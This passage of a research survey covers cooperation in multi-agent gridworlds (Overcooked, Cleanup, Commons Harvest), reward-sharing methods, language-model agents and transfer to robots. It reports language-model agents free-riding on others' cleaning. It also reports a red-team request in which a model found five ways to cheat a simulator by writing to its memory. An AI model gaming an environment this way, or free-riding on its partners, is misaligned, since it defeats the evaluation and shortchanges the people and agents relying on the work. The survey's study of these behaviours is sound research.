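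People also learn during a game, which can hide an agent's faults. In Cramped Room, the 2019 self-play agents always took the same route to the serving area, even with a person standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The cloned players couldn't learn this, which may be why the self-play agents did worse with them than with real people. Short games leave little time for such learning. The 2019 study used games of 400 steps, and the 2025 and 2026 studies with generated kitchens used games of 200. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, partly to see how well agents adapt within a game.

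A person may also want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. A partner trained with fictitious co-play added onions anyway, and the mixed soups were worthless. Cross-play can't reveal this problem if every agent in the test learned from the same reward.

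Almost all of these studies pair one person with one AI. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study with 30 participants, is an exception because it included teams of two people and one agent.

### Where preference and score disagree

Participants in the 2021 study delivered about as many dishes with an agent trained with a cloned model of a human as with one trained in a population of agents, but they clearly preferred the first. Scores and preferences conflicted more sharply in the study by Jha and colleagues. E3T scored highest, but people gave the best ratings to the agents trained on varied kitchens, which also collided with people least often. The ratings advantage over E3T was statistically significant for the version with extra practice on the test kitchen. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent gives way and adapts even when the person's plan is poor, which is pleasant but lowers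 the score.

A high score may not mean much cooperation, either. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), researchers at Arizona State University measured how much each partner's work depended on the other's actions. High-scoring agents often failed to get people to work with them, and the teams' interdependence was consistently low. A strong agent that makes most of the soup itself would produce this pattern.

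McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used CoGrid's kitchen in *Controllable Complementarity* to test whether people want control over their partner. They trained an agent whose behaviour depends on adjustable settings. In their first experiment, 59 people played with the settings hidden. The agent scored higher than a self-play agent on every layout except Forced Coordination, and people preferred the agent that scored higher.

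In the second experiment, 116 people could encourage or discourage the agent from delivering dishes and from putting onions in pots. They also played with versions whose settings they couldn't change. At equal scores, people rated the controllable agent more effective and more enjoyable than one with visible but fixed settings. The difference in ratings was about as large as the effect of 1.3 to 1.5 extra dishes.

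Participants earned a bonus for every dish, yet on three of the five layouts they tended to encourage one of the agent's behaviours and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner. But each person had only three practice rounds with the controls on each layout and nine combinations of settings to choose from, so many may not have known which scored best. In Forced Coordination, where the agent has to do all the cooking and delivering, most people sensibly encouraged both.

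## Cleanup and Commons Harvest: cooperation when interests conflict

In the Overcooked kitchens both cooks earn the same reward, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. Fishing crews that share a fishery have conflicting interests, because each keeps its own catch while overfishing harms them all. Cleanup and Commons Harvest, two gridworlds with apple orchards, recreate that conflict by rewarding each agent separately. Their formal model is a partially observable Markov game, which differs from a Dec-POMDP in that each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ.

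### The rules

In both games, an agent eats an apple by walking onto it and receives a reward of 1. The games differ in what keeps the apples growing.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents share several patches of apples, and an eaten apple grows back only while others remain nearby. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, use these chances:

| Apples left within two cells | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
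|---|---|---|
| three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| one | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| none | 0 | never grows back |

The agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, and the whole group loses the patch for good. Agents also have a beam that sends anyone it hits back to a starting point, so they can guard apples. The "open" layout has no inner walls. The "closed" layout has two rooms, each with one entrance that a single agent can defend. The "partnership" layout gives each room two entrances, so it takes two agents to defend a room.

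In Cleanup, apples grow only while a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. In SocialJax, the river starts clean, and after 50 steps one more cell becomes polluted every two steps on average. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives 40% pollution as the level at which apples stop growing. An agent can clean the river with a beam, but it earns no reward for this and misses apples in the meantime. To do well, a group therefore needs some agents to clean without reward, whereas in Commons Harvest it needs agents to limit how much they harvest.

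Coins is a smaller game for two players. Each new coin is equally likely to have either player's colour. A player earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair therefore gains 1 in total when a player collects a coin of its own colour and loses 1 when it collects one of the other's.

### What makes a game a social dilemma

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The exact definition takes two sets of policies, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Let C(x) be the average return of an agent that cooperates while x of its co-players cooperate, and D(x) the average return of an agent that defects in the same company. With N agents, the game is a dilemma if

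1. C(N − 1) > D(0), so universal cooperation beats universal defection,
2. C(N − 1) > C(0), so cooperating together beats being the only cooperator, and
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), or when x is large (greed), or both.

Fear is a reason to defect because the others might, and greed is a reason to defect because they won't.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C and D as two lines against x. Wherever the D line is higher, an agent does better by defecting. This gap is called fear at the left end and greed at the right end. The first condition requires the right end of the C line to be higher than the left end of the D line.

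Suppose each of five people can pay 1 into a fund, which triples the money and splits it equally among all five. If x of the others pay, someone who pays gets C(x) = 3(x + 1)/5 − 1, and someone who doesn't gets D(x) = 3x/5.

| Others who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: return from paying | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| D: return from not paying | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

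A player always gets 0.4 more by not paying, so both fear and greed give players a reason not to pay. Yet all five get 2 each if everyone pays and nothing if no one does.

Gridworlds have no single action for cooperating, so researchers have to train cooperative and defecting policies. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on their own, then mixed them in different proportions and averaged the results over 30 episodes. In Cleanup, the incentive to defect was greed, because apples grow only if at least three agents clean, but once enough of them do, a defector can eat without cleaning. In Coins and the three Harvest layouts, the incentive was fear, meaning that an agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected, but better by cooperating if all of them cooperated.

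A diagram like this depends on the policies used to make it as well as on the game. Willis and colleagues also tested Commons Harvest, using cooperators trained in a different way, and found that defecting gave an agent a higher reward than cooperating, however many of the others cooperated.

Their third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows that a game designed as a dilemma may not be one. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, split among all five agents. Red gives the eater more immediately, but even a selfish agent earns more reward from eating green in the long run, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow and each agent gets a share of every green mushroom that the others eat later. PPO agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't learn this and ate almost nothing but red, so their low scores came from a failure to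 learn, though they looked like the result of a dilemma.

### From Gathering to SocialJax

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) traces the idea to Gathering, a game in a 2017 paper by Joel Leibo and colleagues. Agents collect apples that always grow back after 25 steps, and two hits from a beam remove a rival for 25 steps. They can share the apples in peace or waste time attacking each other. Also in 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues brought Commons Harvest to multi-agent learning, along with four measures of a group's behaviour: efficiency, equality, peace (how few agents are out of play after a hit) and sustainability (how late in the episode agents collect rewards). Edward Hughes and colleagues added Cleanup in 2018. Agents that learned independently from their own rewards failed to cooperate in these games.

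Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, collected such games into a standard benchmark. Its main addition was a test with unfamiliar co-players. This is harder than cross-play because the co-players may try to exploit the agent as well as having different habits. An agent that learned only among cooperators can score well in training but be easily exploited by a defector.

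Melting Pot takes a lot of computation. Guo's team estimates that using it requires more than 1,000 processors or a very long wait. Its agents see 88×88-pixel images covering 11×11 cells, which every academic team in the 2023 Melting Pot Contest shrank to one value per cell. SocialJax gives agents the 11×11 view directly, with a code for each cell as in MiniGrid, and runs thousands of worlds at once on a graphics processor.

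Its nine environments are Coins, the three Harvest layouts, Cleanup and four others. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or gold for a reward of 8 each if two to four agents strike it within three steps. In Gift Refinement, a token triples when its owner gives it away. This can happen twice, so one token can become nine. Mushrooms is a version of the game that Willis's team studied, and the fourth is a spatial prisoner's dilemma.

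A billion training steps in Coins took under three hours in SocialJax. Guo's team estimates that the same training in Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with one standard training library and 1,300 with another. The paper's main claim is a speedup of at least 50 times, although an appendix gives the range as 30 to 800. The team extrapolated the Melting Pot times from short runs, and part of the gain comes from SocialJax's smaller input. SocialJax is faster only in large batches. In Cleanup, a single SocialJax world runs at 1,100 steps a second, compared with 2,700 for the original.

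However, SocialJax doesn't replace Melting Pot's main test, because its published scores, apart from the Schelling diagrams, come from agents playing with the partners they trained with.

### Making agents care about each other

Researchers have tried to get cooperation by changing what each agent maximises.

**Inequity aversion**, which Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics, makes an agent dislike unequal outcomes. Each agent's recent earnings eᵢ are a running total in which older rewards fade. The agent then maximises

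rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The α term is a penalty for being behind and the β term a penalty for being ahead. If an agent has 4 and its two co-players have 6 and 1, it loses α for the first and 1.5β for the second. Disliking being ahead can lead an agent to do its share of the cleaning. Disliking being behind gives it a reason to fire its beam at anyone who takes more.

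**Social value orientation** gives each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. The current division is the angle θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward), and the agent maximises its reward minus w·|target − θ|, where w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° is an equal split, and 90° gives all the reward to the others. The table shows the group's total return in SocialJax for different targets.

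| Target angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |

Aiming for an equal split solved Coins but did not help in Harvest. One likely reason is that seven agents who strip the orchard together end up equally poor, which satisfies the goal of an equal split.

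**Reward exchange** is the simplest of the methods. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so with n agents it receives

s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

Agents are selfish when the share of their own reward that they keep, s, is 1, and all n agents receive the same amount when s = 1/n. In the five-person fund, paying in costs the payer 0.4 and gives each of the others 0.6. When players share rewards, the payer's net gain is −0.4s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 − s, so paying is worthwhile if players keep less than 60% of what they get.

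### Reward exchange in Coins

Coins has only two players, so each keeps s and hands over 1 − s. An agent that takes its partner's coin gets 1, and the partner gets −2. After the exchange, the taker's gain is

s − 2(1 − s) = 3s − 2

which is zero at s = 2/3. By this calculation, an agent that keeps more than two thirds of its reward should take the coin.

But this assumes that nobody would otherwise have collected the coin. If the partner was about to collect it, the partner would have earned 1 and passed on 1 − s. Taking the coin is then better only if 3s − 2 > 1 − s, which means s > 3/4. The threshold therefore lies between 2/3 and 3/4, depending on how likely the partner is to collect the coin.

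Guo's team trained pairs at five levels of sharing:

| Share kept, s | Gain from taking the partner's coin | Gain if the partner collects it | Pair's return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| 4/5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 93 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 162 |
| 4/7 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 163 |
| 1/2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 164 |

The results fit the arithmetic well. At 4/5, taking the coin still gives a net gain, and the pairs earned little more than half the best return. At 2/3, taking it gives no net gain, but leaving it earns a third of a point whenever the partner collects it, and the pairs did almost as well as those with a fully shared reward. Guo's team tested no values between 4/5 and 2/3, so the results don't show where in that range the change happens.

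Sharing also helped at 4/5, although it didn't remove the temptation to take a partner's coins. At that level, an agent's own coin is worth 0.8 to it and its partner's only 0.4, so an agent that sees both should go for its own. Selfish agents have no such preference, because both coins are worth 1 to them. They collected about 101 coins of their own colour, and their return of 39 implies that they also took about 62 of their partners'. That total is about the same as for the fully sharing pairs, whose agents collected only their own colour.

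### How much sharing the larger games need

Willis's team defines the game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains the better choice. To estimate it, the team first trained seven agents selfishly and then lowered the share they kept, s, in stages of 18 million steps, with five independent runs. The test is demanding because the agents have to abandon a stable, selfish way of playing.

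In the selfish stage of Commons Harvest, two to four agents kept the orchard going without any sharing, but five or more stripped it. The problem grows with group size because an agent that eats an apple gets the apple's full value but bears a smaller share of the damage in a larger group.

Cooperation returned at s ≈ 0.29 in Commons Harvest and s = 0.25 in Cleanup. At these levels, each of the seven agents counts a co-player's apple as worth 40% of its own in Commons Harvest and 50% in Cleanup. Even then, the seven Commons Harvest agents together collected less than one agent did alone in the same orchard.

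SocialJax has results for more games. In this table, 0.5 means that an agent counts a co-player's reward as worth half its own.

| Worth of a co-player's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

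Cleanup again did best at 0.5, and a fully shared reward cut the return almost by half. When every agent receives the same reward, agents struggle to learn which of their actions helped, and an idle agent earns as much as a busy one. Guo's team concludes that open Harvest needs a fully shared reward, but the gap between 393 and 420 is no larger than the spread between training runs, so slightly less sharing may work as well.

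Reward exchange also leads to specialisation. In one of Willis's recorded Cleanup runs, the selfish agents cleaned only until apples appeared and returned to cleaning when the apples ran out. After training with exchange, one agent cleaned full time, ate no apples, and received a share of the reward from the apples the others ate.

### Who does the cleaning

A group can earn a high total while one of its agents earns nothing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five-agent Cleanup groups in which each agent added the others' average earnings to its own reward. These groups produced the most apples, about 1,530 an episode, but the poorest agent earned nothing and two of the five did 96% of the cleaning. The added reward affected what the agents learned, but it transferred no apples to the cleaners, so they got none.

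The paper's main objection to social preferences is that they need information agents wouldn't normally have. An agent can see another eat an apple but can't see what the apple was worth to the other agent. Mohamed's team therefore had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw the others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. Combined with inequity aversion and an estimate of each agent's future reward, this led to a nearly even split, with each agent eating about a fifth of the apples and doing about a fifth of the cleaning. Their total was roughly 12% below the best total.

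The estimate of future earnings matters because an agent that has just cleaned the river appears to have earned little, even though apples are about to grow for it. But when agents could see only a 15×15 window, the estimate misled them, and cooperation under inequity aversion collapsed.

Results were worse in Commons Harvest. Agents with access to the others' true rewards collected more apples than agents that had to estimate them, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent. Inequity aversion with true rewards performed very poorly. In this version, firing a beam subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the reward of any agent it hits. Agents penalized for being behind either fired at each other or nearly stopped eating, and their groups averaged a return of −1,935.

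### OpenSocialJax: language models and hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested language models on versions of the two games with hidden rules. In Cleanup, the models knew from their instructions that apples need a clean river, but not how to clean it. In Commons Harvest, they knew that a patch eaten bare never recovers, but not which apples to eat.

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and agents have to lighten it in stages before it turns to water. They make combined tools by picking up two basic tools in a particular order. With four basic tools, there are 16 possible sequences. Seven of them work, each with a different effect, so there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 possible rule sets. In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. Each colour has two hidden rankings of the stages,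 one by points and one by how fast the apple grows back, so the most valuable stage may be the slowest to regrow. This gives 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible rule sets.

Five copies of the same model play together for five trials of up to 400 steps, with the same map and rules throughout. Each copy sees 11×11 cells, can't send messages, and never learns the others' scores. A program records the rules each copy has discovered. Each copy also writes its own notes on how to play and condenses them into a short list after every trial. Guo's team tested eight models on three rule sets per game.

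| Model | Cleanup: first apple eaten, trial 1 | Cleanup: same, trials 2–5 | Cleanup: total cleaning after trial 2 | Harvest: apples eaten at best stage | Harvest: points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | step 157 | step 47 | slightly down | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | step 145 | step 74 | down | 52% | 10.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | step 142 | step 94 | down | 42% | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | step 170 | step 75 | steady | 35% | 8.3 |
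| GLM-5.3-Flash | step 237 | step 153 | slightly down | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | step 209 | step 179 | down | 46% | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | step 299 | step 188 | down | 37% | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | step 390 | step 257 | up | 37% | 8.4 |

Working out the rules clearly helped models in OpenCleanup. Most models spent a quarter to a third of the first trial testing tools. In later trials they spent almost no time on this, and apples appeared much sooner. For several models, though, scores peaked in the second trial and then declined.

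This is partly because fewer agents cleaned. Guo's team measures this with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does all the cleaning. The number fell over the trials for almost every model. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma, this was probably a sensible division of labour, since their total cleaning and scores held up. In the GPT-6, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek teams, total cleaning and scores both fell, which looks like free-riding.

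The copies' notes suggest how it started. In one GPT-6 Luna team, one copy ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells and ate none. The first concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Each copy sees only its own score, so one that eats while the others clean has good reason to think that eating works.

In OpenHarvest, every team ate the orchard bare before the end of every trial. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly beat a simple script that eats apples as soon as it can. Claude's orchards lasted much longer than the other models', but their lifetimes peaked in the second trial and then fell. From the third trial on, nearly all copies of Claude had decided that restraint wasn't worthwhile because the other players would take the apples anyway, though those players were copies of the same model, reasoning in the same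 way.

Claude's higher score came more from timing than from restraint. Dividing points by the average value of an apple suggests that a Claude copy ate about 16 apples per trial, against roughly 14 for every other model. Claude earned more mainly because it ate nearly three quarters of its apples at their best stage. The other models had also learned most of the payoffs by the fifth trial (63% to 78%, against 76% for Claude), but they often ate apples too early.

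Guo's team also put five different models in one game. In OpenCleanup, the Claude agent kept cleaning even after noticing that another agent never did. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The agents that cleaned least gained the most, while Claude scored far below what it earned in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, one careful agent could not protect the orchard. Claude soon wrote "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast", and its score fell to the level of the rest.

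Each copy was told that only the apples it ate itself would count, so these results don't show that the models are selfish by nature. In a separate test, Guo's team told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and the others to care only about themselves. Five group-minded copies earned more than five selfish ones in both games, but a selfish copy among group-minded ones earned more still.

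The team also tested only three rule sets per game. It ran no games with the rules revealed, so it is unclear how much hiding the rules hurt cooperation. The eight models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, whose policies did best with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2.

### Why other language-model teams cooperated

Two other studies from 2026 got much more cooperation out of language models in the same family of games.

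Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a policy as a Python program, which all ten agents in the game ran. The model then used the results to revise the program, three times in all. In Gallego's Cleanup, an agent loses 1 reward each time it fires the cleaning beam. Gemini's first programs earned the team 0.45 per step. After three revisions, the team averaged 1.79 when Gemini was given only the average reward, and 2.75 when it was also given the measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

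Gallego's explanation is that the same low reward can result from too few cleaners, which leaves the orchard bare, or too many, which wastes reward on cleaning. Sustainability is low in the first case and equality is low in the second, so these extra measures show whether to add or remove cleaners. Programs written with this information changed the number of cleaners as pollution rose, while those written without it gave fixed agents fixed thresholds. Because the programs could also write to the simulator's memory, Gallego separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat. It found five, including one that moves an agent straight onto apples.

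Mao and Perrault trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026). Before training, the models scored zero. In Cleanup, one fired its cleaning beam on 96% of its steps, usually without turning to face any dirt. Mao and Perrault replaced single moves with a short menu of tasks, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and trained a separate add-on to the model for each of the seven agents. All the agents learned from the team's total score.

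With one of the models, the Cleanup teams went from 0 to about 93 apples in 150 steps. Nobody assigned roles, but in the run Mao and Perrault examined, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners and one barely moved. When all seven shared one add-on, they couldn't settle into different roles, and the average was 0.1 apples. In Commons Harvest, the untrained model with the menu ate 77 apples and stripped all six patches by about step 200. The trained team ate 98, and about 2.5 patches were still alive at step 400, because roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited.

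| | OpenSocialJax | Gallego | Mao and Perrault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model maximises | its own score | the average reward of ten agents | the team's total |
| Who decides | five separate copies | one program for everyone | seven separately trained agents |
| What each agent sees | 11×11 cells | the whole world | a local view, with a menu that can draw on more |
| The rules | partly hidden | known | built into the menu |
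| Cleanup | fewer agents clean over time | number of cleaners follows pollution | stable cleaners and eaters |
| Commons Harvest | every orchard exhausted | not tested | some patches survive |

The first row is probably the most important. A model that writes one program for ten agents to raise their average reward has nobody to exploit, and neither does an agent that learns from the team's total. Both arrangements amount to reward exchange with s = 1/n. They turn the dilemma into a coordination problem, which is still hard but gives no agent a reason to defect. The experiment with GPT-6 Luna supports this reading, since it changed only the stated goal and the teams given the group goal did better.

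The factors in the other rows could matter too, but no study has varied them one at a time. Agents can tell when cleaning is needed if they see the whole river, and they can't agree to take turns if they can't talk to their neighbours. Even with a shared goal, Mao and Perrault's trained teams lost more than half of their apple patches.

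## Tests of whether gridworld findings carry over

The agents in Cleanup, like nearly all the others so far, were trained and tested on grids. Their results could carry over in several ways. A network trained on a grid may work in a richer world, the learning algorithm that performs best on a grid may also perform best elsewhere, groups of people may behave as groups of agents do, and a method developed on a grid may be used to run robots or trains. Success in one of these ways is little evidence of success in the others. For example, an algorithm could be the best choice everywhere even if the networks it trained on grids were useless outside them.

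### Trained networks

The direct test of transfer from MiniGrid is small. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built the same task in MiniGrid and in Miniworld, their 3D library. The agent has to go to an object named in the instruction, such as a red ball. They trained a PPO agent on the grid, copied parts of its network into a new agent, and trained that agent in 3D for 200,000 steps.

The network has a part that reads the instruction, a part that processes the view, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The team didn't copy the part that processes the view, presumably because the grid agent receives codes for cells and the 3D agent receives a colour image. The table shows the percentage change in the area under the reward curve, with standard deviations, from using the copied parts instead of starting from scratch.

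| Parts copied from the grid agent | Copied parts keep learning | Copied parts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| critic | +4.0 ± 3.2 | +2.8 ± 2.7 |
| instruction reader | +0.1 ± 6.8 | −3.8 ± 8.4 |
| critic and instruction reader | +3.2 ± 2.8 | 0.0 ± 4.0 |
| actor | −8.9 ± 14.4 | −4.7 ± 15.0 |
| actor and instruction reader | −20.7 ± 13.9 | −13.2 ± 9.6 |
| all three | −9.5 ± 9.2 | −31.0 ± 16.5 |

The largest gain, 4%, is little more than one standard deviation and comes from the best of twelve settings, so some of it may be luck. The paper doesn't report how many runs each figure averages. The harm from copying the actor is also noisy, but all six settings that copied it did worse than starting from scratch. One likely reason is that a copied actor starts out acting confidently on features that no longer mean what they did on the grid, whereas a copied critic affects only how the agent learns.

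Practice on the grid didn't help people either. Five people played ten episodes of a four-room task in MiniGrid and then ten in Miniworld, which is 3D, while five others went straight to Miniworld. In Miniworld, the first group averaged about 0.87 and the second 0.90. The gap of 0.03 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.04.

The individual scores suggest that the gap comes from a few episodes. They are consistent with three complete failures in 50 episodes for the people who had practised and one in 50 for those who had not, with scores of around 0.9 in the other episodes. Beginners were already so good at the task that practice could improve their scores only slightly. Everyone also needed the first episode to learn the controls, which the researchers had assigned to random number keys, and an average over ten episodes would hide a benefit limited to the first.

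Trained networks can transfer to much more different environments if their inputs keep the same meaning. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of agents to play football in a very crude simulator, then ran the same policies on humanoid robots. The simulator uses continuous positions instead of a grid, but it leaves out about as much as a gridworld does. Its robots are rectangles that move exactly as commanded, without legs, balance or momentum. On the real robots, separate software recognised the ball and the players and handled walking, so the policy received the same kind of information and gave the same kind of command as in the simulator.

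The first version failed even in simulation. Labiosa and Hanna then slowed the simulated robots to the real robots' speed and added random noise to the ball's movement when a robot pushes it. They also made the simulation less realistic by making the robots about four times their true size, halving the size of the goal, and having kicks take no time. The real robots had ten attempts from each of six starting situations.

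| Version of the simulator | Goals scored in 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| all the changes | 50 |
| robots move too far per step | 37 |
| robots have their true size | 31 |
| no noise on the ball | 17 |

The real robots played worse as a team when the training simulator modelled them at their true size. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that too much realism stops the agents from ever experiencing teamwork, so they learn only to play alone. In a detailed simulator, the policies scored in 88% of attempts on average, against 91% for the hand-tuned program of a leading robot football team. The attempts were short set pieces with two robots on a side, while the tuned program plays whole matches.

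### Rankings of algorithms

Researchers often use gridworlds such as DoorKey to choose an algorithm for a larger environment, but few want to transfer the trained agent itself. Choosing an algorithm this way works only if the algorithms rank in the same order in both environments.

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) tested whether gridworld findings carry over, using DQN, a method that learns to predict the future reward of each action, and Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN. The original evidence for Rainbow came from 57 Atari games and took about 34,200 GPU hours, with five runs per game and five days per run. They repeated the comparison on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on MinAtar, which shrinks five Atari games to 10×10 grids. A MinAtar run took 12 to 14 hours.

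"Revisiting Rainbow" reached the same overall conclusion as the earlier Atari work, that an agent with all the improvements is better than plain DQN. But one improvement, learning the full distribution of possible returns instead of just the average, had less consistent effects. It had helped on Atari, but adding it to DQN made performance worse on some small tasks, including one of the MinAtar grids.

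DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, a measure of prediction error that gives outliers less weight, but it did much better with plain mean squared error on every small task. Obando-Ceron and Castro then ran 60 full Atari games and found that mean squared error with a newer optimiser, Adam, was far better than the Huber loss with DQN's original optimiser. With the original optimiser, the Huber loss still tended to do better, so the advantage of mean squared error on the small tasks did not carry over to every choice of optimiser.

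*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides more recent but less direct evidence by comparing five methods on full Atari games. In the first nine games alphabetically, Rainbow beats DQN in eight, which agrees with the results on small tasks. PPO, the algorithm behind most of the gridworld results in earlier sections, comes last in all nine. The agents had only 2.5 million steps, and PPO tends to need many more because it uses each batch of experience briefly and then discards it. This is a good reason to be careful with rankings from fast gridworlds, where a billion steps are quick to run and an algorithm that needs many steps can look like the best one. The order may well change on a robot that needs hours to collect a few thousand steps.

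Rankings of methods also vary within large benchmarks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares methods that learn from recorded play. Of five methods on its Atari list, Decision Transformer scored highest on Asteroids and lowest on Asterix. If results on one Atari game can't be used to predict the ranking on another, it is unreasonable to expect results on a small grid to do so.

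### Groups of people in Cleanup

Researchers used Cleanup as a model of human cooperation for years before anyone compared the agents with people. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. In one condition, each player had their own colour and everyone could see how much each person had recently cleaned. In the other, all the other players looked alike and no one could see how much each had cleaned. Players could also fine each other, which took 4 points from the sender and 40 from the target.

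The team trained 120 agents with an extra reward for reputation. If c is an agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average, the extra reward is

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

where α is about 2.7 and β about 0.18. An agent that has cleaned 2 units less than average loses 5.4, and one that has cleaned 2 units more loses only 0.36. Agents therefore mainly avoid falling behind. In the anonymous condition, the program corrupted what agents received about the others' cleaning.

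Both people and agents cleaned more and scored higher when players could tell each other apart. They also took turns at the river instead of each looking after their own stretch. The table shows roughly how much of the variation the change of condition explains, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Effect of identifying players | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| more cleaning | 39% | 78% |
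| higher group score | 22% | 87% |
| more turn-taking | 9% | 71% |
| less territorial behaviour | 31% | 58% |

The directions all match, but the sizes don't. Turn-taking in particular was a much weaker tendency in people than in agents.

The match on anonymity is not very surprising, because an agent that cares how its cleaning compares with the others' can't act on that without knowing what they did. Turn-taking is better evidence, since the reward depends on how much an agent cleans, not when or where. Even so, the reward pushes everyone towards the average, which rules out one obvious alternative, a few full-time cleaners. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later account of the same experiment, suggest that turns are easier to discover than territories. An agent in the orchard that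 sees a cleaner leave the river soon finds fewer apples, so it can learn when to take over. Agents that start by moving at random almost never keep to separate territories long enough to learn that this works.

Hughes and Zhu's team also argue that earlier agent designs, such as inequity aversion, would not reproduce the effect of anonymity, because those designs respond to rewards or to how much others clean, not to who cleans. This follows from the formulas, but the team didn't run those agents. Other designs also divide the work differently from people. The agents that Willis's team trained with reward exchange, and the language models that Mao and Perrault trained on a team score, settled into permanent roles, so someone who had studied only those agents would have made the wrong prediction about people.

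The agents' only help was an input telling them that cleaning counts as a contribution. The people played the same grid as the agents, so the experiment tests whether agents can predict human play in Cleanup, not whether they can predict how people manage a real river.

### Robots on a grid

Warehouses are a natural use for gridworlds, because many already have robots moving between marked cells. Grid suites such as POGEMA are based on multi-agent path finding, in which each robot has to reach its own goal without hitting another. The standard version of the problem lets a robot move to any neighbouring cell in one step, whichever way it is facing.

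Real robots take time to turn. *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates robots that move at up to 0.5 metres a second and turn at up to 30 degrees a second, on cells one metre wide. At those speeds, ignoring acceleration, a robot takes 2 seconds to cross a cell and 3 seconds to make a quarter turn. A robot that starts facing east and has to go five cells east and five north would take 23 seconds if it turned once, but 47 seconds if it alternated between east and north. The two routes take the same time in a gridworld where every move takes one step.

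| Route | Steps on the standard grid | Quarter turns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| five east, then five north | 10 | 1 | 23 seconds |
| a staircase | 10 | 9 | 47 seconds |

The two routes get the same score in the grid, but one takes twice as long. MiniGrid would have shown the difference because its agent uses a step for every turn, but in most of the multi-agent grids in earlier sections, agents can move in any of the four directions without turning first.

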